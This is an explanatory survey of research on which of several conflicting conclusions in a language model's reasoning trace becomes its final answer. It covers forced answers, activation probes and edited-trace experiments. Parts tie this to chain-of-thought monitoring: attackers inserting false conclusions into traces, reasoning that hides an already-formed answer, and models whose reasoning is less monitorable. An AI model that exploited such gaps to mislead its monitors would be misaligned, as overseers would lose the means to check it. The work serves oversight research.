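# Which of several conflicting conclusions in a reasoning trace becomes the final answer

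## What does it mean for a trace to hold conflicting conclusions?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it replies. This working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, can run to thousands of words. In it, the model often reaches one answer, rechecks it, then tries another method and gets a different one. The trace may therefore state several answers to a question with only one correct answer. The reply usually gives a single final answer, which is what users see and graders score.

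Suppose a model must find the smallest positive whole number that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4 and remainder 2 when divided by 5. Its trace states 11, then 12 twice. It then states 7, divides 7 by 4 and by 5, and gets the required remainders. Finally, it states 27, and the trace ends. The correct answer is 7. The number 11 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 5, 12 leaves no remainder when divided by 4, and 27 meets both conditions but is not the smallest number that does. This trace is invented and tidier than real ones. Because the first answer (11), the most repeated (12), the checked (7) and the last (27) are all different, the model's reply would show which of them it had used.

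A monitor is a person or program that reads traces to predict or judge what a model will do. To do this, it has to identify which of several stated conclusions the model will act on. Defenders also need this information, because an attacker who can insert a false conclusion into a trace gains more if models copy the last conclusion than if they tend to use one that has passed a check.

### How a trace becomes a reply

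A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token given all the text so far, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares the trace to a scratchpad, where the model writes down intermediate results and uses them as input because it can do only a limited amount in a single step of computation. In the example trace, the 11 and both 12s each stay in the input for every token after them, even after the model writes 7.

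In many models, special markers separate the trace from the reply. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used a template with one pair of tags around the reasoning and another around the answer. The reasoning part is called the thinking block. The model has to generate the token that closes this block, and sometimes it never does. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes small Qwen models that, on some prompts, reasoned indefinitely until the testers imposed a limit of 32,000 tokens. The answer stage begins after the closing marker. The same network keeps generating tokens in the same way, with the question and the whole trace as its input.

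Li, Shi and Li (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, write the two stages as two draws from one model. Let q be the question, C any documents supplied with it, r the trace and a the answer. In ordinary use:

r ~ p(r | q, C), and then a ~ p(a | q, C, r)

The sign ~ means "drawn from", and the bar means "given". The second draw depends on r as a whole, and the formula has no separate term to record which candidate was chosen, that 12 appears twice, or that 7 passed its divisions. If final answers tend to match the last candidate, or the checked one, the model has learned that tendency, and researchers can find it only by experiment.

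Training also does not specify which conclusion in a trace should become the final answer. DeepSeek-AI trained its R1-Zero model by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many outputs and training strengthens whatever led to high reward. The reward gave equal weight to a correct final answer and to putting the reasoning inside its tags, and DeepSeek-AI did not constrain the reasoning itself. Under such a scheme, the example trace gets full reward if the reply is 7 and loses the accuracy part if the reply is 27. Training therefore favours whatever way of using a trace most often gave correct replies on the training problems. If correct answers usually came last in those traces, copying the last candidate would have earned as much reward as weighing the checks in the trace.

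The Qwen team came a little closer to imposing a rule. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the team removed examples from its first stage of reasoning training if their thinking was inconsistent with the summary that followed. This filtering should teach a model to make its reply agree with its trace, but it doesn't settle the example, where replies of 7 and 27 would each agree with a statement in the trace.

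### Four selection rules

Four simple rules could describe how the final answer relates to the candidates. Each makes a different prediction for the example and implies that certain changes to the trace should change the final answer.

| Rule | Predicted final answer | A change that should alter the reply |
|---|---|---|
| First candidate | 11 | Put another number in place of 11 |
| Last candidate | 27 | Delete the final line; the prediction becomes 7 |
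| Most repeated candidate | 12 | State 27 twice more; the prediction becomes 27 |
| Best-checked candidate | 7 | Move the two successful divisions from 7 to 27 |

All four rules are somewhat plausible. The first-candidate rule would hold if models settled on an answer early and spent the rest of the trace elaborating on it. The last-candidate rule matches how people read each other's working, where a later line normally replaces an earlier one, and the last candidate is also closest to the reply. The most-repeated rule would follow if each statement of a number slightly raised its probability. The best-checked rule is the one we would want a careful solver to follow, though "checked" is a matter of degree. Dividing 7 by 5 and by 4 shows that it meets both conditions, but 27 would pass the same checks. Showing that 7 is the smallest such number also requires noticing that the only smaller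 number with remainder 2 on division by 5 is 2, which leaves the wrong remainder on division by 4.

A model need not follow any of these rules strictly. Replies usually involve random sampling, so the same trace may lead to 7 on one run and 27 on the next, and a rule is a claim about which candidate gets the most probability. A model might also combine rules, for example by giving the last candidate unless an earlier check counts against it. The reply might not depend on the candidates at all. For a sum this small, a model could work out 7 again during the answer stage, or produce it from the question with no trace.

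### Mentioned, asserted and retracted

Before anyone can apply a rule, they have to decide what counts as a candidate and how firmly the trace has to state it. A trace can mention 11 ("Could it be 11?"), assert it ("So the answer is 11"), or retract an earlier assertion of it ("Wait, 11 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 5"). *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that phrases such as "wait" or "alternatively" often mark this kind of reconsideration, so researchers can search for them. But a trace can also abandon a candidate without comment by moving on to the next.

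These distinctions can change what a rule predicts. Suppose the last line of the example read "27 works too, but it is larger". The trace would then only mention 27, so the last asserted candidate would be 7, and the last-candidate rule would agree with the best-checked rule. Or suppose the trace had retracted 12 after dividing it by 4. A plain count would still put 12 ahead with two statements, while a count that leaves out retracted candidates would give a three-way tie between 11, 7 and 27. Researchers have to decide what counts as a candidate, and some use a broad definition. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) counts even a question, "So the answer is 5?", as a candidate.

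*Beg to Differ* (2025), a study of reasoning in several languages, has an error category for traces that conclude with more than one option and no clear preference, for example both A and D. It is hard to define a trace-answer mismatch for these traces, because a mismatch is a final answer that differs from the conclusion the trace ends on. The clearest form of conflict is a trace that asserts two or more incompatible answers and retracts none of them. The remainder example has this form if we read its five statements as plain assertions.

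### The text, the forced answer and the probe

At a given point in a trace, the stated conclusion can differ from the answer the model would give if it had to stop there, and both can differ from the answer its internal activity indicates. After the second 12 in the example, a reader would infer from the text that the model's answer is 12. Researchers have two ways of testing that inference.

One method is to cut the trace and make the model reply at once, which produces a forced answer. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, do this after every sentence. They keep the first i sentences, add the marker that closes the thinking block, add a few words that open an answer, and let the model continue. This gives an answer trajectory A₀, A₁, …, Aₙ, where A₀ is the answer with no reasoning. For mathematics problems, *Same Beliefs, Different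 Policies* (2026) closes the block, opens an answer box and allows at most 32 tokens to fill it. For multiple-choice questions, researchers can read off the probabilities of the option letters.

Suppose the example, with one candidate to a step, gives the trajectory 7, 11, 12, 12, 7, 7. The text ends on 27, but the forced answer stays at 7. Datta and colleagues count an answer switch wherever two neighbouring answers differ, so this trajectory has three switches, from 7 to 11, from 11 to 12 and from 12 back to 7. The text also changes three times, but its last change, from 7 to 27, never appears in the trajectory. Datta and colleagues also look for brief flips, where the answer changes for at most three steps and then returns to its earlier value. By that definition, the move through 11 and 12 and back to 7 is a single flip. They treat such flips as local instability and smooth them out by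 accepting a new answer only after it has lasted a set number of steps.

Aₙ, the forced answer after the final sentence, is nearly the final answer itself, since the two can differ only because of the added opening words and random sampling. Earlier forced answers are more hypothetical, because they show what the model does after an interruption that would not normally occur. The Qwen team uses the same method to cap thinking time, inserting a sentence about the user's limited time and then closing the block. It reports that the ability to answer from unfinished thinking was "not explicitly trained" and was a by-product of training one model both with and without thinking. The model also keeps computing between the cut and the answer, so if it replies 7 after a trace that has stated only 11 and 12, it may have found the 7 after the cut.

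The other test uses the model's activations, the long list of numbers that each layer produces for each token. Researchers record activations from many traces and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the coming answer from them. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes on traces cut at random lengths, then ran them at every position to get a running probability for each of the options A to D. They also collected forced answers and had a second language model predict the answer from the same partial text, with "N/A" allowed if the text did not yet indicate one. When the probe or the forced answer gives the final answer well before this text-only reader does, the model has an answer available that its trace does not yet show. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative.

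A successful probe shows that information about the answer is present in the activations. It does not show that the model uses the information, and still less that the answer is right. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, keep three things apart for this reason: the true answer, the answer the model eventually gives, and its present preference among the possible answers. They calculate the preference directly, without a probe. For a fixed wording of each possible answer a, they add up the log-probabilities that the model assigns to its tokens. (Where an answer has several wordings, they add the probabilities of the wordings together.) This gives a score S(a), which they convert into a share:

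P(a) = exp S(a) / Σ exp S(b), with the sum running over all the answers allowed

When the only allowed answers are "yes" and "no", the difference δ = S(yes) − S(no) shows which one the model favours and by how much. Zhang and colleagues count the model as committed from the first point where δ favours the eventual answer by at least 2, a share of about 88%, provided that the favoured answer does not change again before the answer appears in the text. For the remainder question, one could allow 7, 11, 12 and 27 and track each number's share along the trace. These shares would compare only those four numbers in those particular wordings, so they would not show whether the model was leaning towards 47.

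Written steps may entail an answer without helping to produce it. *Drop the Act* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of faithfulness. Temporal faithfulness concerns whether the model keeps writing after its answer is already recoverable, logical faithfulness whether the written premises entail the answer, and causal faithfulness whether the visible steps caused the internal computation. The divisions in the example entail that 7 meets both conditions. But if the model would have answered 7 before it wrote anything, they may have had no part in producing that reply.

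Models differ in how much of their computation passes through the text, and the share may be shrinking. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) quotes OpenAI's disclosure that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, shows "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" and can do many more tasks with no written reasoning. Experiments on conflicting conclusions mostly use open-weight models such as Qwen3, gpt-oss and DeepSeek-R1, whose traces and activations outsiders can inspect and alter. The results may not apply to a model that does more of its computation outside the trace.

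### Why the rules are hard to tell apart

The most direct approach is to collect traces that models wrote without an experimenter's intervention, extract the candidates from each, and compare them with the final answer. But natural traces seldom look like the example, because their candidates mostly agree. In the mathematics traces that Kang and colleagues studied, more than nine in ten candidates after the first left the previous answer unchanged. A typical trace for the remainder question would reach 7, do the two divisions, state 7 again and stop. The reply would be 7, as all four rules predict, so the trace couldn't distinguish between them.

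This overlap has ordinary causes. A model tends to get an easy problem right early. It normally checks an answer by writing it again, which raises that answer's count. Once a check succeeds, there is little left to do, so the checked answer is often also the last. A correct answer is therefore likely to be early, repeated, checked and last, so a rule can match nearly every reply even if it plays no part in what the model does.

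Traces with some disagreement give only limited help in telling the rules apart. If a trace states 11, then 7 with a check, then 7 again, and the reply is 7, the first-candidate rule fails but the other three all predict the reply correctly. Such traces also probably come disproportionately from problems near the limit of a model's ability, so findings from them may not generalize. The type of task matters too. In school arithmetic, the answer is usually the last step of the reasoning, which leaves little room for the reply to differ from the trace's conclusion, as *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) points out.

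Forced answers give a finer record. If the forced answer was 7 before the trace ever stated 7, and was still 7 after the trace stated 27, the last-candidate rule does badly on that trace. But a trajectory only records when the answer changed, not which sentence changed it, because each new step can add several things at once, such as another candidate, another repetition or a check. Letting the model continue undisturbed from some midpoint doesn't help either. Zhang and colleagues note that if the model always takes its most probable token, it will reproduce the ending it wrote before, so the constant answer is no sign of an early decision.

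To isolate a cause, researchers edit the trace and check whether the reply changes. They delete the line with 27, change one of the 12s to another number, remove the divisions, or insert a conclusion that the model never wrote. The changes listed in the table of rules are experiments of this kind.

Edits can mislead too. In a common design, experimenters corrupt the early, middle or late third of a worked solution and measure how far accuracy falls. Garcia (2026) objects in *The Last Word Often Wins* that benchmark solutions commonly end with a line such as "The answer is X", so corrupting the late third also destroys the only place where the answer is written out. A large fall in accuracy therefore doesn't show whether the model relied on the late reasoning steps or on the stated answer. Garcia's remedy is to remove only the answer line and run the test again. Garcia also gives the model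 the question with no trace. If it still answers 7, as a strong model would here, then a reply of 7 with the trace is no evidence that the divisions mattered.

The placement of the edited trace also matters. Li and colleagues gave models identical stored traces in two arrangements. In the first, called continuation, they placed the trace inside the model's own thinking block, closed the block and let the model reply. In the second, a separate call, they put the trace in the user's message, followed by the evidence, and switched thinking off. Models resolved conflicts between trace and evidence very differently under the two arrangements, so a result from one may not hold for the other. Planted conclusions raise a similar doubt. A model would be unlikely to write "so the answer is 27" in the middle of working that pointed to 7, and how it handles text it didn't write may be a poor guide to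 how it handles its own.

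## How often does the first answer survive to the end?

A reasoning model's final answer to a mathematics problem is usually the first answer it writes in its trace. Models much more often replace the answer they would have given before any reasoning. Researchers have treated both of these as the model's early answer, which makes their results look more contradictory than they are.

A first answer might survive because the model favours whichever answer came first, because most first answers are right, or because later checks are too shallow to expose the wrong ones.

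### From one written answer to the next

Kang and colleagues ran eight open-weight models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of mathematics problems. They sampled 32 traces for each of 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a hard American school competition, and four for each of 83 problems from the easier AMC. They sampled one trace for each of 675 Olympiad Bench problems and 500 Math500 problems, for a total of 3,427 traces per model. Math500 is the easiest set, and the best models solve more than 95% of its problems.

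A separate language model, gpt-oss-120b, read each trace line by line and listed every candidate answer. It only had to recognise when a line answered the question, not solve the problem itself. Human raters checked 426 of its candidates, from 100 traces, and accepted 94%. A rule-based program then marked each candidate right or wrong.

Kang and colleagues call the text between two successive candidates a reflection, and sort reflections into five types by what happens to the answer. A right answer can stay right or turn wrong. A wrong answer can stay the same, change to a different wrong answer, or turn right. The invented trace from the previous section, with the candidates 11, 12, 12, 7 and 27, contains every type except right to right.

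Over 90% of the reflections in real traces left the answer unchanged, and in most cases fewer than 2% corrected a wrong one. Averaged over the five benchmarks, final answers were only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than first candidates. For Qwen3-8B, accuracy rose from 81.2% to 84.7%.

The 90% figure is a share of reflections, not of traces that keep their first answer. Qwen3-8B wrote almost seven candidates per trace on Math500, so each trace contributed about six reflections. If 5% of those reflections changed the answer, as many as 30% of the traces could contain a change. The figure also includes plain repetition, because the extractor was instructed to record every restatement. If the model works out 7 and writes "so the answer is 7" on the next line, that counts as a confirming reflection even though the model checked nothing. But repetition can't explain the whole pattern.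 *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) counts only rechecks of earlier results, with GPT-5 as the judge, and finds that 85–95% of them confirm the earlier result.

Kang and colleagues also tested whether a model would report the candidate it had just written. They closed the thinking block after a chosen candidate, from the first to the sixth, and let DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen3-8B write the reply. The reply gave a different answer in under 0.5% of cases. But they had kept only traces that reached the correct answer and stated it more than six times, so the model could solve these problems and the traces contained little disagreement. When the cut falls after the first candidate, that candidate is also the last and only one. The test shows that models reliably repeat an undisputed answer (or work it out again), but it provides little evidence about disputed ones.

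A second experiment used a less selective set of traces. Kang and colleagues trained a small detector to spot candidate answers as they appeared and stopped Qwen3-8B at the first one. Average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, close to the accuracy of the first candidates, and the model used 30% fewer tokens.

Training seems to improve first answers much more than it improves later correction. When Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two ordinary models on traces that ran to the sixth candidate, the models scored about 4 points higher than after training on traces cut at the first. Nearly all of that gain came from better first candidates. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on two other models, adding 4.6 and 7.7 points to first-candidate accuracy but only 0.3 and 0.1 points to the contribution of later reflection. Adding more examples of corrected mistakes to the fine-tuning data didn't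 help either. A wrong candidate had only about a 4–6% chance of being followed by a right one, whatever the share of such examples.

Models often do much of their reasoning before they state a first candidate. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 12,254 tokens before its first candidate and 3,705 after it. On Math500, the split was nearly even, at 2,522 and 2,345. By the time a model gives its first answer to a hard problem, it may already have found and fixed many errors, which a count that starts at the first candidate leaves out. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningFlow*, labelled the steps of 1,260 traces from five models and found that checks on a step in progress were about three times as common as checks on a finished answer (19.1 against 6.1 per trace). When these early checks led to a correction, the new step was more likely to be valid than the one it replaced.

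### The answer before any reasoning

The answer trajectories of Datta and colleagues start earlier, with the forced answer that a model gives when it has written no reasoning at all. To smooth out brief flips, they use a rule called hold-for-k, which accepts a new answer only once it has appeared k times in a row:

Ãᵢ = Aᵢ if the last k forced answers, up to and including Aᵢ, are all the same; otherwise Ãᵢ = Ãᵢ₋₁

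Here Aᵢ is the forced answer after sentence i and Ãᵢ is the smoothed one. Suppose a multiple-choice question gives the trajectory C, C, B, C, D, D, D, and k is 2:

| Sentences read | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | C | C | B | C | D | D | D |
| Smoothed answer | C | C | C | C | C | D | D |

The raw trajectory switches three times, from C to B, back to C, and then to D. Smoothing removes the single B because it doesn't appear twice in a row, and this also removes the first two switches. The only switch left is from C to D, and it comes one sentence later than in the raw trajectory because D counts only from its second appearance.

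For Qwen3-4B, Datta and colleagues report that the answer changed in only 32% of queries, and that the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last switch. The 32% seems to count only lasting changes. Weighted by the number of queries in each task, the smoothed trajectories give about 31% and the raw ones about 37%. Either figure averages over very different tasks:

| Task (Qwen3-4B) | Queries with no switch, raw | Queries with no switch, smoothed | Average switches, raw | Average switches, smoothed |
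|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 58.6% | 67.0% | 3.59 | 0.61 |
| Numeric answer | 19.4% | 23.5% | 7.15 | 1.64 |
| Search query | 53.5% | 63.0% | 0.85 | 0.41 |
| Choice of tool | 97.7% | 98.8% | 0.21 | 0.02 |

When the model picks one tool from a list, reasoning almost never changes its choice. On numeric mathematics questions, reasoning changes the answer at least three times out of four. This is consistent with Kang and colleagues' results, because a model can drop its immediate answer and still keep the first one it writes down. For example, it might start with a poor guess, work for thousands of tokens, write down 113 and then confirm that answer.

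The 760 tokens are also weaker evidence of an early decision than they seem. Qwen3-4B wrote 43% of its reasoning on numeric questions after the last raw switch, which puts that switch past the midpoint of the trace. The timing depends on the model too. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) places the point where the answer stabilises at 13–23% of the way through the trace for gemma-4-26B in many cases, and at 43–68% for gpt-oss-20b. (Probes on activations can also find the coming answer early, which matters mainly for monitoring.)

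In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) measured how accuracy grows along the trace. They cut traces from three Qwen3 models and two gpt-oss models into tenths and recorded the probability of each option letter at every cut. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, accuracy across the models was 31–42% with no reasoning and 49–73% with the full trace. The steepest gains came in the last 40% of the trace. The probability of the eventual answer rose throughout, so these models' answers were not generally fixed at the start.

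Ballon and colleagues also tested whether the content of the reasoning caused these gains by replacing each partial trace with random tokens, reasoning about another question, or its own tokens in shuffled order. Full original traces added 18 to 33 points to accuracy across the two benchmarks. Random tokens changed it by no more than about 4 points, another question's reasoning often lowered it, and shuffled tokens added at most 11. The models' confidence rose during the trace, but by the end they were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. On GPQA Diamond, they had dropped a correct immediate answer on 7–11% of questions.

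Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the immediate guess more thoroughly in *The First Impression Problem*, by sampling 64 answers without reasoning for each question. On AIME 2024, DeepSeek-R1's most common guess was right for 3.3% of problems, or one in 30. With reasoning, the model solved 76.7%. On a letter-counting task with questions in Chinese, the figures were 55.8% and 99.2%. A model that always kept its first guess could not have scored so well with reasoning.

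The first guess still influences the final answer somewhat. Dang and colleagues fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on wrong answers to letter-counting questions it had previously guessed well. After reasoning, it got 83.4% of those questions right, compared with 89.5% for a version trained on wrong statements about other words. Training on correct answers to questions it had guessed badly gave 76.6% accuracy, compared with 67.0% for a similar baseline. Changing the guess therefore changed final accuracy by 6 to 10 percentage points, but reasoning still corrected most of the false guesses.

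A strong immediate guess can lead a model to reconsider the first answer it writes. In the main comparisons, traces were 21–43% longer when the guesses were further from the reasoned answer. Dang and colleagues suspected that the model kept returning to the question and reviving its guess. They tested this by deleting the question from the prompt as soon as the trace stated an answer. The text after that answer shrank by 31–53%, while accuracy stayed roughly level or rose. In these cases, the first written answer was right often enough that much of the reconsideration after it was unnecessary.

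### What a bad start does

Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* that the first step of a trace has an outsized effect on the final answer. They define the first step as everything before the word "Alternatively", which often marks a change of approach. They sampled 64 traces for each of 60 AIME problems and dropped the problems that a model always or never solved. They then made the model give an answer right after the first step. For the smaller of their two models, a 7-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, final accuracy was 40% lower on average when this early answer was wrong. The gap was 43% for the hardest group of problems and 33% for the easiest.

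This is a correlation, and part of it must come from differences in problem difficulty. A harder problem makes both the early and final answers more likely to be wrong, even if neither affects the other. Grouping problems by difficulty reduces this effect, but difficulty still varies widely within each group.

Liao and colleagues therefore took a correct worked solution that the model had written as its reply, removed the lines that announced the final answer, and put the rest at the start of a new thinking block, followed by "Alternatively". In a second version, they changed the result in the remaining text by 1 or 10. One altered solution contains the correct values m = 100 and n = 13 but gives m + n as 103 instead of 113. The experiment showed that a wrong result at the start can survive to the end, even when a single addition would expose it. The 7-billion-parameter model's final accuracy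 was 94.8% with the correct version and 28.5% with the altered one. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 71.4% and 37.0%.

A faulty start seems to do less harm when it isn't a complete solution. Liao and colleagues built a benchmark of 53 problems, each with a flawed first step that two smaller models had failed to recover from. One of these steps subtracts two lengths that it should have added, and stops before reaching any answer. Seven of the eight models they tested lost 3.7 to 11.4 percentage points, or about two to six problems. The largest, Qwen3-235B-A22B, lost nothing. These losses aren't directly comparable with those in the edited-solution experiment, which used different models and problems.

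Ballon and colleagues found a similar effect when one model took over from another. They took traces in which a weaker model had reached a wrong option and gave the first part of each to other models, most of them stronger. On GPQA Diamond, models that saw the first 20% of a trace and had to answer at once repeated the wrong option in 28–51% of cases, depending on the pair of models. With 80% of the trace, they did so in 50–66%. When they could continue reasoning before answering, the rates fell to 15–33% and 30–57%. Some of the repeated errors would have happened anyway, since questions that mislead one model often mislead another. But on the same questions and partial traces, models were less likely to repeat the wrong option when they could reason further.

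### Does survival show a preference for the first answer?

Successive answers to an easy problem would often agree even if the later ones were unaffected by the earlier ones. If a model has a 95% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, two independent attempts will both be right about 90% of the time. Wrong first answers are more informative about whether earlier answers influence later ones, because correctness can't explain why they survive.

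The accuracies that Kang and colleagues report set a minimum on how many wrong first answers later turned right. On Math500, Qwen3-8B's first candidate was right in 92.2% of traces and its final answer in 97.4%. Of the 7.8% of traces that began with a wrong answer, at least 5.2 points' worth, or two thirds, must have ended with the right one. The true share is higher if some right first answers turned wrong. The same calculation for four models gives:

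| Model | Math500: first → final accuracy | Wrong first answers put right, at least | AIME 2025: first → final accuracy | Wrong first answers put right, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 92.2% → 97.4% | 67% | 67.9% → 70.8% | 9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 90.9% → 93.9% | 33% | 74.5% → 77.0% | 10% |
| Magistral-Small-2506 | 94.0% → 97.0% | 50% | 70.4% → 72.9% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 95.2% → 98.4% | 67% | 85.8% → 86.2% | 3% |

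On the easy problems, these models corrected between a third and two thirds of their wrong first answers, which is hard to reconcile with a strong general preference for the first answer. Some of the apparent corrections may be extraction errors, since the raters rejected 6% of candidates and only 5–9% of Math500 traces began with a wrong answer. But with the same extractor, the correction rate was much lower on AIME 2025. This suggests that a model is most likely to replace a wrong first answer when it is able to find a better one.

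On hard problems, most wrong first answers may go uncorrected because the model can't solve the problem. Datta and colleagues tested trajectories on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, where accuracy was only 5.2%. The smoothed answer never changed on 48.9% of questions. Even if every correct answer was among these, the model kept a wrong answer from beginning to end on about 44% of questions. A model with no idea of the right answer has little reason to switch, so the survival of these wrong answers doesn't prove a preference for them.

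Most wrong final answers may not date from the start of the trace either. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) tracks the errors that Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reasons about images, made on multiple-choice questions. The wrong option had taken the lead for good by the midpoint of the trace in 33.8% of these errors, and did so later in the rest.

An early answer might persist because it influences the text that follows. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) describes an idealised process in which a model draws a first hypothesis and then generates every later token with that hypothesis in its input, which makes text that fits the hypothesis more probable and text that contradicts it less probable. The paper assumes this "lock-in", and the corrections on Math500 show that it is far from complete. Survival also depends on whether the model checks the answer. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) finds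 that traces ended straight after stating a final answer 57% of the time under ordinary conditions and 68% of the time when the prompt contained a long additional input. Answers can therefore survive more often with the longer prompt because the model checks them less, even if its preference for them is no stronger.

Rebus puzzles, in which pictures and the layout of words encode a phrase, are a better test because first answers are so often wrong. *AhaPro* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared the first and final answers of eleven recent models on 400 of them. Each model corrected between 3% and 23% of its wrong first answers. Qwen 3.8 Max did best, and its accuracy rose from 50.0% to 58.4%. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 12%, but its visible reasoning averaged only 105 characters per puzzle, so it may have considered and dropped other answers in reasoning that wasn't visible.

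Guo and colleagues then took traces in which a model had noticed that its answer conflicted with the clues, and had the model continue with or without its earlier reasoning. Without that reasoning, models kept the wrong answer significantly less often but found the right one only slightly more often. So the earlier reasoning makes a model more likely to keep a wrong answer, but removing it mostly leads to a different wrong answer or none.

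Even this influence may not come from being first. Guo and colleagues removed the model's arguments for its candidate along with the candidate itself. In the solutions that Liao and colleagues edited, the altered result was both the first candidate and the latest, and a full page of working led up to it. An experiment on order alone would give a model two equally well-supported answers and swap their positions.

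## Does the last conclusion in the trace win?

The last conclusion in a trace has the advantage of being closest to the reply, and models are known to give extra weight to recent text in some tasks. In *Counting on Thinking*, Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026) showed seven models a series of letters, one per conversation turn, and asked which of two target letters had appeared more often. When the models answered without reasoning, the last few letters affected their answers far more than those in the middle, although every letter should have counted equally.

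Training probably also teaches models to repeat the last conclusion, since most training traces end on the answer that the reply gives. A model that had only learned to copy the last answer would pass Kang and colleagues' truncation check, in which replies almost always repeated the candidate just before the cut.

In ordinary traces, though, the last conclusion has often also been repeated and checked. To test how strongly it influences the final answer, experimenters need cases where there is good reason to reject it. Li and colleagues created such cases by changing the evidence after the model had finished reasoning.

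### A finished trace against new evidence

Li and colleagues took questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, two collections whose questions require facts from two or more paragraphs. For each question, they made a second version of the supporting paragraphs by replacing the correct answer throughout with another of the same type. For example, they changed the birthplace of the television host Jimmy Fallon. A language model proposed the replacements and then answered the question from each version separately. They kept only the pairs for which the model gave the intended answer both times, 683 from HotpotQA and 417 from MuSiQue.

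Each model then wrote one trace from the original evidence and one from the edited evidence. The researchers kept the pairs in which each trace stated the answer its own evidence supported and didn't mention the other answer. They then gave the model the original evidence with the trace from the edited version, or the reverse, and asked for a short answer. That answer could match the evidence in the input, the conclusion in the trace, or neither. As a control, the researchers also paired each trace with its own evidence.

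The models answered in both arrangements described earlier: continuation, where the trace is in the thinking block after the evidence, and a separate call, where it is in the user's message before the evidence.

Under continuation, every model repeated the outdated conclusion in 65.6% to 87.0% of conflicts, depending on the model and dataset. A separate call made this much less common. On HotpotQA, gpt-oss-20b followed the evidence in 24.0% of conflicts under continuation and 78.0% in a separate call. For the three models that answered both ways, the separate call raised the share of conflicts in which they followed the evidence by 29.9 to 60.6 percentage points. On the uncrossed pairs, where trace and evidence agreed, it lowered accuracy by at most 1.9 points for gpt-oss-20b and Google's Gemma4-E4B.

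A model's prior knowledge also affects the outcome. In a separate call, Qwen3-14B followed the outdated trace in 46.9% of HotpotQA conflicts when the trace contained the original answer, but only 21.2% when it contained the invented one. Under continuation, the figures were 75.4% and 69.0%, so the model usually repeated even an invented conclusion that contradicted the documents and anything it might have remembered.

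Larger models followed the evidence a little more often. On the HotpotQA pairs that all four sizes of Qwen3 had in common, the 4-billion-parameter model followed the evidence 8.7% of the time under continuation, and the 32-billion one 21.4%. This 12.7-point gain is much smaller than the 46.0 points that Qwen3-14B gained from a separate call. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a larger model that answered only by separate call, followed the evidence in 58.4% of its conflicts.

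Deleting the trace and measuring how far accuracy falls is a common test of whether a model uses its trace, but it would not have revealed the difference between the arrangements. On the uncrossed pairs, deleting the trace lowered accuracy under both arrangements, by amounts that never differed by more than 4.7 points. A model can therefore benefit about equally from a trace in two settings and still be much more likely to overrule it in one of them.

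These results show that a finished conclusion is hard to overturn with contrary evidence that comes before it. They don't show that the conclusion's position is the reason, because each outdated trace supported only one answer, which was therefore the first, the last and the most repeated.

### How much of the effect comes from order

A separate call differs from continuation in where the trace sits, whether the trace or the evidence comes last, and how the instruction is worded. To test the effect of order, Li and colleagues changed only the order in the separate call, putting the evidence first and the trace last. The table gives the percentage of conflicts in which the model followed the evidence. The last column shows how much of the difference between continuation and the ordinary separate call disappears when the trace comes last.

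| Model and dataset | Continuation | Separate call, trace last | Separate call, evidence last | Share of gap closed by order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, HotpotQA | 24.0% | 70.8% | 78.0% | 13% |
| gpt-oss-20b, MuSiQue | 11.8% | 41.8% | 62.1% | 40% |
| Gemma4-E4B, HotpotQA | 13.6% | 37.8% | 74.2% | 60% |
| Gemma4-E4B, MuSiQue | 9.5% | 22.9% | 59.5% | 73% |
| Qwen3-14B, HotpotQA | 14.1% | 28.8% | 60.1% | 68% |
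| Qwen3-14B, MuSiQue | 10.7% | 13.5% | 40.7% | 91% |

Order accounts for most of the gap for Gemma4-E4B and Qwen3-14B. Both models strongly favor whichever source comes last, whether that is a trace or a set of documents. Order matters less for gpt-oss-20b, where most of the gap comes from moving the trace into the thinking block and restoring the original reasoning instruction. Those two changes were made together, so the experiment doesn't show which of them matters.

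When the separate call labelled the trace as the model's own earlier reasoning, evidence-following rose by 3.2 to 7.7 points. This is evidence against the idea that models defer to a trace because they recognise it as their own.

A conclusion that comes last can still lose if the evidence is hard to use. The figures above are for evidence that contained only the supporting paragraphs. Adding the irrelevant paragraphs that normally accompany each question reduced evidence-following in the ordinary separate call from 62.1% to 41.3% for gpt-oss-20b on MuSiQue, and from 60.1% to 45.5% for Qwen3-14B on HotpotQA. The rate for Gemma4-E4B on HotpotQA barely changed.

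### What the final line carries

If replies depend mainly on the last conclusion, a model should do nearly as well with only the final line of a trace as with all of it. Li and colleagues tested this on 2,000 ordinary questions from each dataset, where the trace and the evidence did not conflict. They gave two Qwen3 models all the paragraphs, varied how much of the trace the models received, and had them answer by continuation. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference answer.

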